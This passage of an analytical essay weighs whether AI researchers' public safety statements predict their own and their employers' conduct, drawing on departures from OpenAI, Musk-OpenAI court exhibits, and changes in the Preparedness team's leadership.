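Some researchers who leave also get much more help than others in publicising their accounts. This help explains why an account became famous but has no bearing on whether it is true. Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he decided on his own to leave and then asked members of the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at nonprofits, some of which have funders connected to the effective altruism movement, quickly shared his posts. Critics saw a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said that the decision to speak out was his alone.

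Court records have a different bias, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other but chooses which ones to show. Musk's lawyers wanted emails in which the founders promised to serve humanity, and OpenAI published others in which Musk had sought control for himself. Neither side had much reason to look for messages about how many chips the alignment researchers received. The exhibits therefore contain much more about the founders' motives than about the day-to-day division of compute, which is what a study of research priorities needs most.

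### People and their employers

Bengio, Sutskever and Leike each said that AI safety was their priority, and each has built his career around it since. All three were eminent enough to choose their own work. Sutskever declared this priority in October 2023, and his work over the next three years was consistent with it, but OpenAI's actions over the next three months were not.

Fear may take much longer to change what an ordinary employee does. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence at school and worried about the subject while at OpenAI, but for three years his worries did not change his work. A friend at the company tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but he carried on, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one were necessary.

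In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from leading Preparedness, its main team for tracking catastrophic risks, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025 to become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare, and described the change as a return to hands-on building. The team lost both leaders in less than a year, but the moves don't show that either man had stopped worrying about catastrophe.

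An individual's statement is therefore the better predictor, at least for people senior enough to decide what they work on. It helps to predict an organisation's behaviour only to the extent that the speaker controls the budget and expects to keep controlling it. Sutskever did not control OpenAI's budget in 2023. He now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and has no product to protect, so if it starts to rush releases or neglect alignment, he will not be able to blame someone else's control of the computing resources.
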